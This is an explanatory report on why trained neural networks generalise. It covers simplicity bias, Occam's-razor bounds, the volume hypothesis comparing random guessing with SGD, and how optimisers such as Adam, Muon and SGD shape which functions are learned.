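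The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for independent tokens than for pairs. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that real text has and the artificial text lacks. Later it fell again, at least in the larger models. By then the models could use the earlier part of a text to work out its statistics, and the loss fell from the beginning of a text to its end. Belrose and colleagues hypothesize that this ability caused the later fall, because the two appeared at about the same time.

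Newer tests are consistent with this order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that larger models move further towards longer n-grams and away from shorter ones. But the models still gave words that are common overall a higher probability than how often they follow the preceding four words would justify. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that image generators also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

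*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests a rival explanation, that training may favour patterns that occur often, which in natural data happen to be the simple ones. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in text, because a word always occurs at least as often as any phrase that contains it. The sine wave results are evidence against the rival as a complete explanation, since the network learned the fast waves last even when they were ten times as strong. The bright pixel result supports it, if a strong pattern can be treated like one that occurs often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the best evidence would come from changing the training data in a controlled way, which researchers seldom do at realistic scale because of the cost.

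### When the simple function is the wrong one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four modern image networks on images that each contained two clues to the class, a simple digit and a more complex photograph. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. All four networks used only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their predictions, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

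The simple clue in that experiment was always right. In another experiment, with 50 input numbers, a single threshold on one of them gave the right answer only 95% of the time. Any of the other 49 was enough to classify every example correctly, but only if the classifier could separate seven alternating bands. The networks scored 98% to almost 100% on the training examples but only 94% to 95% on new ones. They had fitted most of the exceptions to the simple rule without learning the bands, which would have classified those exceptions correctly. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple input, the same networks learned the bands and classified everything correctly.

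Other work on the subject has also relied on constructed datasets like these. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies had no general definition of a "feature" and therefore used images in which the features are obvious. The experiments show that the preference can be strong enough to lower accuracy, but they don't measure how often this happens with ordinary data.

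Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked at more ordinary tasks in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. They replaced ReLU with activation functions tuned to each dataset and measured how much the network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. For image classification, tuning hardly helped, and tuning that started from ReLU produced a smooth version of it already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and tuned activations closed the gap by letting the output change abruptly, for instance from one day of the week to the next.

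The largest difference was on 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. A single activation tuned on all the tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The networks were small, and tuning gives any method an advantage, but the image results suggest that tuning alone achieves little. Whether remainders count as simple depends on the measure. A preference for short programs would favour the remainder rule, which takes one line to state, but a preference for low frequencies works against it because its output keeps dropping back to zero as the numbers grow.

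### Does Occam's razor explain generalisation?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Several researchers, including Wilson, use it to explain the success of deep learning. They argue that a large network can represent almost anything, but training finds a simple function among those that fit the data, and simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the justification for this argument comes from an older theory about something else.

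The older theory concerns sets of functions. If someone fixes a set of M functions before seeing n examples, then with 95% probability the training error and the true error differ, for every function in the set at once, by at most

√((ln M + ln 40) / 2n)

For a thousand functions and 10,000 examples, the bound is 2.3 percentage points. It depends on the functions only through their number, so it is the same for straight lines and wild zigzags. A set that can produce every labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has at least 10^50,000 members. For a set this large, as in the random-label experiment, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

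The newer explanation depends on three claims: that training favours some perfect fits over others, that it favours the simpler ones, and that simpler fits generalise better. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the first. They have doubts about the second, because the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. They know of no theorem that establishes the third, and they think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

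But a theorem of the kind that Wilson cites comes close. Choose a code for functions in advance, such as a programming language. With 95% probability, every function that fits all n examples and has a code of K bits has a true error of at most

(K · ln 2 + ln 20) / n

With 50,000 examples, a perfect fit that takes 7,200 bits to describe has an error of at most about 10%. For random labels in ten classes, a perfect fit almost always takes about 166,000 bits or more, so the bound is again useless.

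Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such guarantees rest on an assumption about the data. This is true before training. After training, anyone can count the bits needed to describe the trained function, and if there are few, the guarantee holds however complicated the world is, provided that new examples come from the same source. The older theory's rule for trading fit against simplicity works in much the same way, since its guarantee also depends on which subset the chosen function turns out to belong to. The contrast between sets and single functions is therefore less sharp than they suggest.

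Their main conclusion still holds. The bound applies to any code, including one that gives jagged functions short descriptions and smooth functions long ones. A jagged function that fitted the data and had a short description in that code would have the same guarantee. The guarantee is stronger when the code happens to suit the data, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that a code based on low frequency, low rank or short programs will do so.

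Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap: the world is simple, people collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns, or particular kinds of data have a structure that particular networks exploit. The results on tables and remainders make the first hard to defend as a general claim. The third has the most evidence. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that photographs have characteristic higher-order correlations that deep networks are good at finding, and they cite the experiments of Refinetti and colleagues in support. Such an explanation is easier to test than a general appeal to Occam's razor, because it has to be made separately for each kind of data and can fail for some of them.

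## Does the preference come from gradient descent or from the architecture?

Trained networks could favour simple functions because gradient descent steers towards them, as it provably does in some linear models. Or simple functions may occupy so much of the space of possible weights that almost any search would end at one. Under the volume hypothesis, which applies this second idea to generalisation, weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data.

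One way to separate the effects of gradient descent and the architecture is to train a network by guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network gets every training example right. This procedure follows no gradient, so any preference for certain functions must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that maps each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

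For example, suppose a unit has two input bits and outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0, and 0 otherwise. If b, w₁ and w₂ can each be +1 or −1, there are eight settings but only six functions. Three settings give the function that is always 0, and the other five functions get one setting each. No setting gives the parity of the two bits. The constant function gets more settings because fixing two of the three values can be enough to produce it. If b and w₁ are both −1, the unit outputs 0 whatever w₂ is.

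Random computer programs behave similarly. If only the first K bits of a program matter, a random string begins with the right bits with probability 2^(−K), however many bits follow. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related theorem, by which the probability of a function f is at most 2^(−aK(f)+b) for maps of a suitable kind, where K(f) is the function's description length and a and b depend on the map. This is only an upper limit, and they acknowledge that it does not prove any particular map is biased.

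They therefore measured the bias in a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. There are 128 possible inputs, which gives 2^128, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can represent almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice. But some functions came up repeatedly, and a standard compression method could greatly shorten the outputs of all the frequent ones.

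The r-th most common function appeared in about 1/(89r) of the draws, so the most common one appeared in about 1% of them. Extending this formula to all 2^128 functions gives probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws are too few to measure the frequency of functions much rarer than one in ten billion. Still, a typical setting of the weights gives a simple function, even though a typical function is complex. This difference also matters for counting arguments about the goals of AI systems.

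Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise two later findings. In 2024 Damien Teney and co-authors found that the vast majority of random weights give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* showed that the bias weakens, and generalisation gets worse, when the random weights put the network in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The second finding is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the bias and observing the effect on generalisation.

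### Why guessing could generalise

Suppose a random draw gives exactly the target function with probability p. A function with an error rate above ε gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Guess and check returns such a function only if it draws one that fits before it draws the target. The chance of this is at most e^(−εn)/p. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

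n = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For p = 2^(−100) and an error of 5%, the first term gives about 1,400 examples, and a confidence of 95% adds another 60. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. This is the description-length guarantee from the discussion of Occam's razor, with log₂(1/p) in place of the number of bits.

The argument gives the number of examples that guessing needs but not the number of draws, which could be about 10³⁰ for a function with p = 2^(−100). Valle Pérez and colleagues used a more practical version that replaces p with the total probability of all functions that fit the data. They estimated this total for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and obtained fairly tight bounds on the error.

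Applying this to ordinary training requires assuming that SGD chooses among the weights that fit roughly as guessing does. In Bayesian terms, the distribution of the random weights is a prior, and guess and check samples from the posterior, which is the prior restricted to weights that fit. Chris Mingard and co-authors argued in 2021 that SGD approximately samples from this posterior, though their approximation requires infinitely wide networks.

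In the two-weight example from the start of this report, guessing produces exactly the same distribution of solutions as training from random starts, provided the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers. Gradient descent brings the sum w₁ + w₂ to 2 and leaves the difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged. Guessing conditions on the sum being 2, which doesn't change the distribution of the difference.

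This agreement does not hold in general. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) analyse a bowl-shaped loss in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* and find that gradient descent concentrates more strongly in the steep directions than Bayesian sampling does. If one direction is four times as curved as another, a Bayesian sampler with a broad prior spreads its results twice as widely along the flatter one. Gradient descent shrinks the initial spread like e^(−t) in the flatter direction and like e^(−4t) in the steeper one, so at t = 2 the ratio is about 400. They consider exact Bayesian sampling unlikely in real networks. They find it more plausible to make the weaker claim that, among separate low-loss regions, the probability of training ending in a given one is roughly proportional to its volume.

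### Guessing against SGD

Ping-yeh Chiang and co-authors proposed the volume hypothesis under that name in 2022. They ran guess and check on very small image datasets and compared the results with SGD, grouping networks by their loss after correcting for the size of the weights. Within each group, the two methods produced networks with similar test accuracy. They concluded that the architecture explains most of generalisation and that the bias of SGD is a secondary effect.

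*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and co-authors had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny. SGD then barely changes the weights, even if the boundary between the classes runs very close to some of the examples.

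Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing, all of which correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guessed networks averaged 82.8%. With smaller, standard starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer of their ReLU networks never changes the predicted class. When they started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training data, test accuracy rose in almost every case.

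In this experiment, only a small fraction of the weight settings that fit the training data perform as well as those found by SGD. Random guessing would score 50%, so the architecture alone accounts for about 33 points above chance, and well-initialized SGD adds another 13.5. The result is evidence against the claim that SGD's bias is secondary, but it also shows that the architecture has a large effect.

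Wider networks improved SGD but left guessing about the same. More layers made guessing worse and did not help SGD, which Peleg and Hein attribute to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and their datasets were tiny. Coin flips would get 32 binary labels all correct about once in four billion tries, and random guesses among ten classes would get 30 labels all correct once in 10³⁰. Guess and check therefore cannot be used to study networks with thousands of examples, let alone the amounts of text used for language models.

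### Measuring the volume

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, avoided this obstacle with a simulation method from physics. They treated the weights as positions of atoms and the loss as energy, and estimated how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of such a volume. Zhang (2022) had found earlier, in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, that typical weights that fit the training data generalise well on a small artificial task with points on two spirals.

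On most of Yang and colleagues' tasks, typical weights did better than SGD at the same training loss. With 250 MNIST images and a convolutional network of 362 weights, typical weights scored about 76% and SGD scored 68%. Typical weights also did better at predicting house prices and at classifying a small set of CIFAR-10 images. As a check, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary physical simulation on the MNIST network, and the network's accuracy slowly rose towards the predicted value while the training loss stayed almost constant.

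The advantage shrank as networks became wider. In a regression task on spirals, it vanished at 1,000 units per layer, where the network had more than a million weights, so the result may not hold for large models. The experiment that Yang and colleagues call language modelling also provides little evidence about large models, because they trained only 38,501 weights on top of a fixed chemical language model, to predict a property of polymers rather than the next token.

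Follow-up work found that networks sampled by volume have a larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalises. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. In this analogy, the weights get stuck at values that fit the training data but do not generalise. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on modular arithmetic after memorising new, noisy examples, while networks trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, dropped to about 75%. In these small tasks, the bias of gradient-based training seems to make the result worse.

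### Networks with 30, 300 and 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the number of training examples explained the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The number of possible networks is then finite, although with 75,958 weights it is 2^75,958. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, using a random walk that works as follows:

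1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine.
2. Measure the training and test accuracy of the new network.
3. Always accept the change if the current estimate of g is no larger for the new pair of accuracies than for the old one. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
4. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor f, which makes later visits to it less likely.
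5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

If one pair of accuracies contains a thousand times as many networks as another, the walk proposes it about a thousand times as often. The walk visits both pairs equally often only when the estimate for the first is about a thousand times the estimate for the second, so the final estimates show the relative numbers of networks. To save time, Pakman and colleagues divided the work among several overlapping walks that occasionally exchanged networks. They also searched only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range of ten percentage points around the peak.

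Among binary networks with no training errors, the number of networks peaks at one test accuracy and falls off steeply on both sides, so random sampling would almost always achieve that accuracy. Pakman and colleagues compared it with the accuracy the same networks reached through gradient-based training, using the Adam optimiser with either the full batch at every step or SGD.

With 30 MNIST images, the base network scored 28.5% with random sampling and 58.7% with full-batch training. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives all the results for 30, 300 and 600 images, in that order, and shows leads over random sampling in percentage points.

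| Images and network | Random sampling, % | Lead of full-batch training | Lead of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
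| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

All twelve leads are smaller with 600 images than with 30, but four grow between 300 and 600. For the deeper network on MNIST, the lead of full-batch training rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points and that of SGD from 6.5 to 7.1. On Fashion-MNIST, the lead of SGD rises from 7.3 to 8.4 for the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. These increases may be noise, because the accuracy of the gradient-trained networks varied by several points between runs, but they make the decline between 300 and 600 images much less certain than the decline between 30 and 300.

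The conclusion also depends on whether one measures full-batch training's advantage over random sampling in percentage points or as a ratio of errors. When two methods both approach 100% accuracy, the gap in percentage points shrinks, even if one always makes twice as many errors as the other. With 30 images, random sampling of the base network on MNIST makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. As the number of images grows, this ratio rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

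The number of examples can't be the whole explanation either. With 250 MNIST images, Yang and colleagues' typical networks beat SGD by 8 points, while with 300 images Pakman and colleagues' trailed gradient-based training by 6.5 to 16.6 points. Two other differences between the studies might matter. Yang and colleagues' networks had 362 continuous weights, while Pakman and colleagues' had more than 75,000 binary ones. Yang and colleagues also compared networks at the same low training loss, which favours confident answers, whereas Pakman and colleagues counted every network that gave the right answers.

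With 600 images in ten classes, the typical perfect fit scored between 65.6% and 77.1%, far above the 10% expected from chance. For these networks, the measurements refute an earlier claim by Neyshabur and colleagues that the vast majority of perfect fits in a large network would overfit badly.

Each step of the walk has to test a network on all the training and test images. The longest run took 645 hours for 600 images and about 152,000 weights, so the method is far too slow for a language model. The results for binary weights may also not hold for ordinary weights.

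### Provable effects of width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation with low-rank, partly observed targets. They prove that as the model's width k (the inner dimension of the product) grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random set of weights and ignoring the data.

With two layers and no activation function, each entry of the product is a sum of k products of random weights. When k is large, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the known entries gives no information about the missing ones. For Gaussian weights, guessing beats chance by at most order 1/√k. Gradient descent from small initial weights provably recovers the matrix at any width, given two layers and suitable measurements. Widening the model changes how much of the weight space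 each matrix takes up, but not which matrices the model can represent.

Depth has the opposite effect. If the target has rank 1 and the random Gaussian weights are scaled to keep the product at a fixed size, the probability that a guess that fits the training data generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others. If each layer stretched it 1.5 times as much, twenty layers would stretch it more than 3,000 times as much, leaving the product very close to rank 1. Guessing succeeds here because the architecture favours products close to rank 1, and the target happens to have rank 1.

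These theorems do not carry over directly to large networks. The width result excludes ReLU and allows a fixed margin of error in the fit, so a stricter fit might generalise better. The depth result applies only to models with no activation function. In small experiments with 5 × 5 matrices, Alexander and colleagues saw the same pattern with a variant of ReLU, but these models are very different from a transformer.

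In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) show that with enough clean data, almost all the weights that fit the examples compute the target function exactly, which leaves training essentially no choice between functions. They treat each example as an equation that removes one dimension from the set of fitting weights. For a linear predictor with 100 weights, 101 examples are enough. The theorem requires smooth activations, a target that the network can represent, and noise-free labels, which language-model training does not have. In their main test on MNIST, Yoshida and colleagues used the Adam optimiser to produce the "random" fits, so that test cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of gradient-based training.

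### The chance of drawing a language model at random

Scherlis and Belrose estimated a volume for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They put the probability that random starting weights would already make nearly the same predictions as the model at about one in 10^360,000,000. They counted predictions as nearly the same if they differed on average by at most 0.01 nats, a standard unit for the difference between sets of probabilities.

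Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region around the trained weights in which the predictions change by less than a set amount. They moved away from the trained weights in many random directions and recorded how far they got in each before the predictions had changed by that amount. The region is extremely long in some directions and narrow in others, and random directions almost always miss the long ones, so the estimate tends to be far too low. They reduced this problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling, but they do not know how close the result is to the true volume. The estimate also leaves out distant weights that compute the same function, such as those obtained by reordering the hidden units.

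The volume hypothesis only compares the volumes of different regions that fit the data, so a tiny probability does not refute it. In a more relevant experiment, Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images while it still learned the training data. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended up in a smaller region, as the hypothesis predicts. But gradient-based training produced both networks, so the comparison cannot show whether a typical network that fits the data would generalise as well as the normally trained one.

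For a more direct test, Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour and comparing it with the volume of weights that already show that behaviour. If volume alone determined which behaviour SGD finds, the ratio of the two volumes would be the same for all behaviours that fit the data equally well.

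## Do different optimisers and random seeds find different functions?

Two optimisers can start from the same weights, process the same data in the same order, reach almost the same test error and still find different functions. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, showed this for networks that forecast how much share prices will fluctuate. They trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, and compared each pair of optimisers on each architecture, making twelve comparisons. In eleven of them, the two networks' forecasts were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than the forecasts from repeated runs of a single optimiser. The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the errors differed in size by less than 0.7%. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the comparison closest to language-model training.

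Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser changes a network's "effective expressivity". The architecture can still represent the same functions, so strictly speaking the optimiser changes which of them the network can learn.

### From a gradient to a step

Gradient descent multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same step size η. Adam, for years the default optimiser for language models, in effect gives each weight its own step size. At every step it does the following for each weight:

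1. Update a running average m of the gradient, typically keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new gradient.
2. Update a running average v of the squared gradient in the same way, typically keeping 99.9% of the old value.
3. Correct both averages for having started at zero.
4. Change the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

On the first step, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value, so the ratio is +1 or −1. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that this step uses only the gradient's sign. Sign descent does the same at every step, and theorists often study it as a simplified version of Adam.

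Sign descent gives a third answer to the example 3a + 4b = 10, where gradient descent from zero reached (1.2, 1.6) and the difference-of-squares version approached (0, 2.5). It raises a and b by the same amount at every step, so both end at 10/7, or about 1.43. Adam does the same here if ε is negligible. The two gradients always have the ratio 3 to 4, so dividing m by √v gives the same number for both weights. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest maximum entry. It outputs about 1.43 on the new input (1, 0).

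Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M and splits M into perpendicular directions, each with a strength (its singular value). It then sets every nonzero strength to 1 and takes a step along the result. In practice, a few matrix multiplications approximate this calculation. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, say that Muon trains nearly twice as fast as Adam and that developers now use it to train production language models.

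Suppose the gradient of a 2 × 2 weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The table shows each method's first step without the factor −η.

| Method | Row 1 | Row 2 | Strengths of the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Adam or sign descent | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |

If Muon treats the pair (a, b) as a matrix with one row, the matrix has only one direction, so Muon ends at (1.2, 1.6), as gradient descent does. Muon and gradient descent differ only when the matrix has several directions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, Adam reaches the perfect fit with the smallest maximum entry, while Muon reaches the one with the smallest spectral norm (largest singular value).

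### A different margin for each optimiser

In classification, gradient descent tends to maximise the margin relative to the Euclidean size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves similar results with other measures of size, which are the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam and the largest singular value of any weight matrix for Muon. In the earlier example with inputs (3, 4) and (10, 0), both labelled +1, gradient descent turns the weights towards an angle of 53 degrees. Adam turns them towards 45 degrees, because (1/7, 1/7) is the smallest weight vector, by Adam's measure, that scores both inputs at 1 or more.

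The theorems need a long list of conditions:

- The network is homogeneous, and its output varies smoothly with the weights. This rules out ReLU but allows its square.
- There are two classes, and the loss has an exponential tail.
- Training runs in continuous time, with a step size that decays at a suitable rate.
- The direction of the weights converges, and the margin stays positive in the limit. Gronich and Vardi assume this.
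- Adam runs without the constant ε.

As in Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent, the limit satisfies only the first-order conditions, so the margin need not be the largest possible. The result also depends on leaving out ε. In an earlier theorem that kept ε, a version of Adam without momentum maximised the Euclidean margin, because the gradients eventually became so small that ε dominated the denominator.

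Gronich and Vardi also trained networks with one hidden layer to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent achieved the largest Euclidean margin and Muon the largest spectral one. Adam and sign descent with momentum did best on the margin defined by the largest weight. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU, which the theorems do not cover. Gronich and Vardi do not establish which of these margins leads to better generalisation.

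### Learning components together or in turn

A deep linear network trained by gradient descent from near zero learns the components of the data one by one, strongest first. Dragutinović and colleagues show that a simplified version of the Muon optimiser, with exact singular values and no momentum, learns them together. Each component grows as the square of training time t until it reaches its full strength s. If two components have strengths 1 and 0.1, both reach 0.1 at t ≈ 0.32, when the weaker one is complete, and the stronger one keeps growing until t = 1.

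In their routing task, this difference changed how networks generalised. Seven input sources each encode the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed vector at one of seven outputs. Each source and each output has its own layer, but all signals pass through a shared middle layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. The networks trained with SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right vectors for the other 35.

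Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by how gradients add up. A representation that serves all the pairings receives gradient from all of them, so under SGD it grows faster than representations that serve only one. Muon equalises the gradient strengths, which removes this advantage. The middle layer trained with SGD had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task, while the one trained with Muon had a much higher effective rank.

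They found a similar difference in a small transformer that counted around a circle of eight numbers in fixed skips. After training on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD version handled the unseen skip of −2 almost as well as the familiar skip of 2, while the Muon and Adam versions did poorly. SGD's advantage disappeared when they added layer normalisation or ordinary feed-forward layers, or switched to cross-entropy loss. Language models normally use all three, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same difference in them.

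*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares nine optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. With the best step size for each, gradient descent, Muon and two others brought the relative error below 0.3. Adam and four similar methods never did, and Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of step sizes.

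Singh attributes the division to a symmetry. In a model W = UVᵀ, rotating U and V together leaves W unchanged. Gradient descent and Muon reach the same W from a rotated start, but Adam does not, because it squares each entry of the gradient separately and those entries depend on the choice of axes. The queries and keys that determine a transformer's attention have the same symmetry. Singh used Adam to train two transformers that initially differed only by such a rotation, and their attention matrices ended up 56% apart.

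Muon found a nearly correct low-rank matrix in Singh's task but missed the low-rank solution in the routing task. Singh notes that the solution depends on both symmetry and how fast a method increases small singular values relative to large ones. Step size also matters, since Muon recovered the matrix poorly at the step size that fitted the measurements fastest.

### Misleading features

Learning the strongest component first can also be harmful. Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with SGD on six benchmark datasets in which an easy feature usually, but not always, indicates the right answer. In Waterbirds, for example, the background of a photograph usually matches the bird's habitat. Adam did better than SGD on all six datasets.

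One of the six used images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, like those of Shah and colleagues, except that the digit agreed with the label only 95% of the time. In the worst group of test images, SGD reached 0.8% accuracy and Adam 14.2%, so both networks relied mainly on the digit. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam, so both networks had learned something about the photographs, and Adam's had learned more. In another experiment, a coloured patch indicated the class during training. After the researchers swapped the colours, the SGD network was right 66.6% of the time and the Adam network 86%.

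The theory uses points in the plane, with one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one above the other. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal, which produces a straight boundary. Sign descent moves both coordinates of a unit by the same amount, so some units end up pointing diagonally and the boundary bends around the left cluster. The bent boundary is closer to the best possible one. In a test with Adam itself, the gain was only 0.32 percentage points.

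These results seem to contradict the bright-pixel experiment, in which SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and also did better than Adam. Feature strength can reconcile them. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps if that feature is the reliable one and hurts if it is the misleading one. Adam and Muon learn the two features more evenly, so both effects are smaller. Brightening the pixel changed its strength directly and put SGD behind Muon, so the explanation doesn't depend on inferring strength from the order of learning, which would be circular. SGD also fell behind Muon when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

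### Language models trained with different optimisers

SGD trains GPT-style models poorly, so the practical choice is between Adam, Muon and their relatives. Ruan and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 354 million weights and found that those trained with Muon coped better with corrupted text and adapted better to new tasks. However, they gave both optimisers the same training budget, and Muon makes faster progress, so part of its advantage may come from being further along in training rather than from finding a different kind of function.

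Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) support this reading in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained GPT models with six optimisers from the same starting weights on the same web text, then measured the loss on 20,480 batches of new text. Switching optimisers raised or lowered the loss by nearly the same amount on every batch. After 2,000 training steps, agreement with Adam was above 0.95 for all five other optimisers, on a scale where 1 means a perfectly uniform shift. The weights and internal representations differed greatly between optimisers, so the models did not agree simply because they had stayed close to their shared starting weights. Training on text from a different source could substantially change the pattern of losses across batches.

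A uniform shift in loss is limited evidence that two models compute similar functions, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, and averaging over a batch hides differences between tokens. Two models could match on this measure and still give different probabilities to the other possible continuations. Tests on specific tasks also show little difference, though. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two language models of 130 million weights, one trained with Muon and one with AdamW, whose losses differed by 0.017. The Muon model scored higher on four of seven tasks and the AdamW model on the other three, and their average accuracies were 0.3 points apart. For text like the training text, the optimiser seems to affect how far training gets much more than which function it finds.

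### Step size, batch noise and flat minima

The step size η can also affect which solution training finds. Suppose the weights are at a distance w from a minimum whose curvature is h, so that the gradient is h·w. One step changes the distance to (1 − ηh)·w. If ηh is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the original distance and the weights move away. With η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum with a curvature above 20, and larger steps rule out more of the sharp minima. Small batches have a similar effect because their noise keeps pushing the weights out of sharp minima. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which larger steps and smaller batches led to flatter minima.

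Many researchers believe that flat minima generalise better. One argument is that if nearby weights do equally well, a rough, and therefore shorter, description of the weights is enough. Flat minima also take up more volume, which connects this idea to the volume hypothesis.

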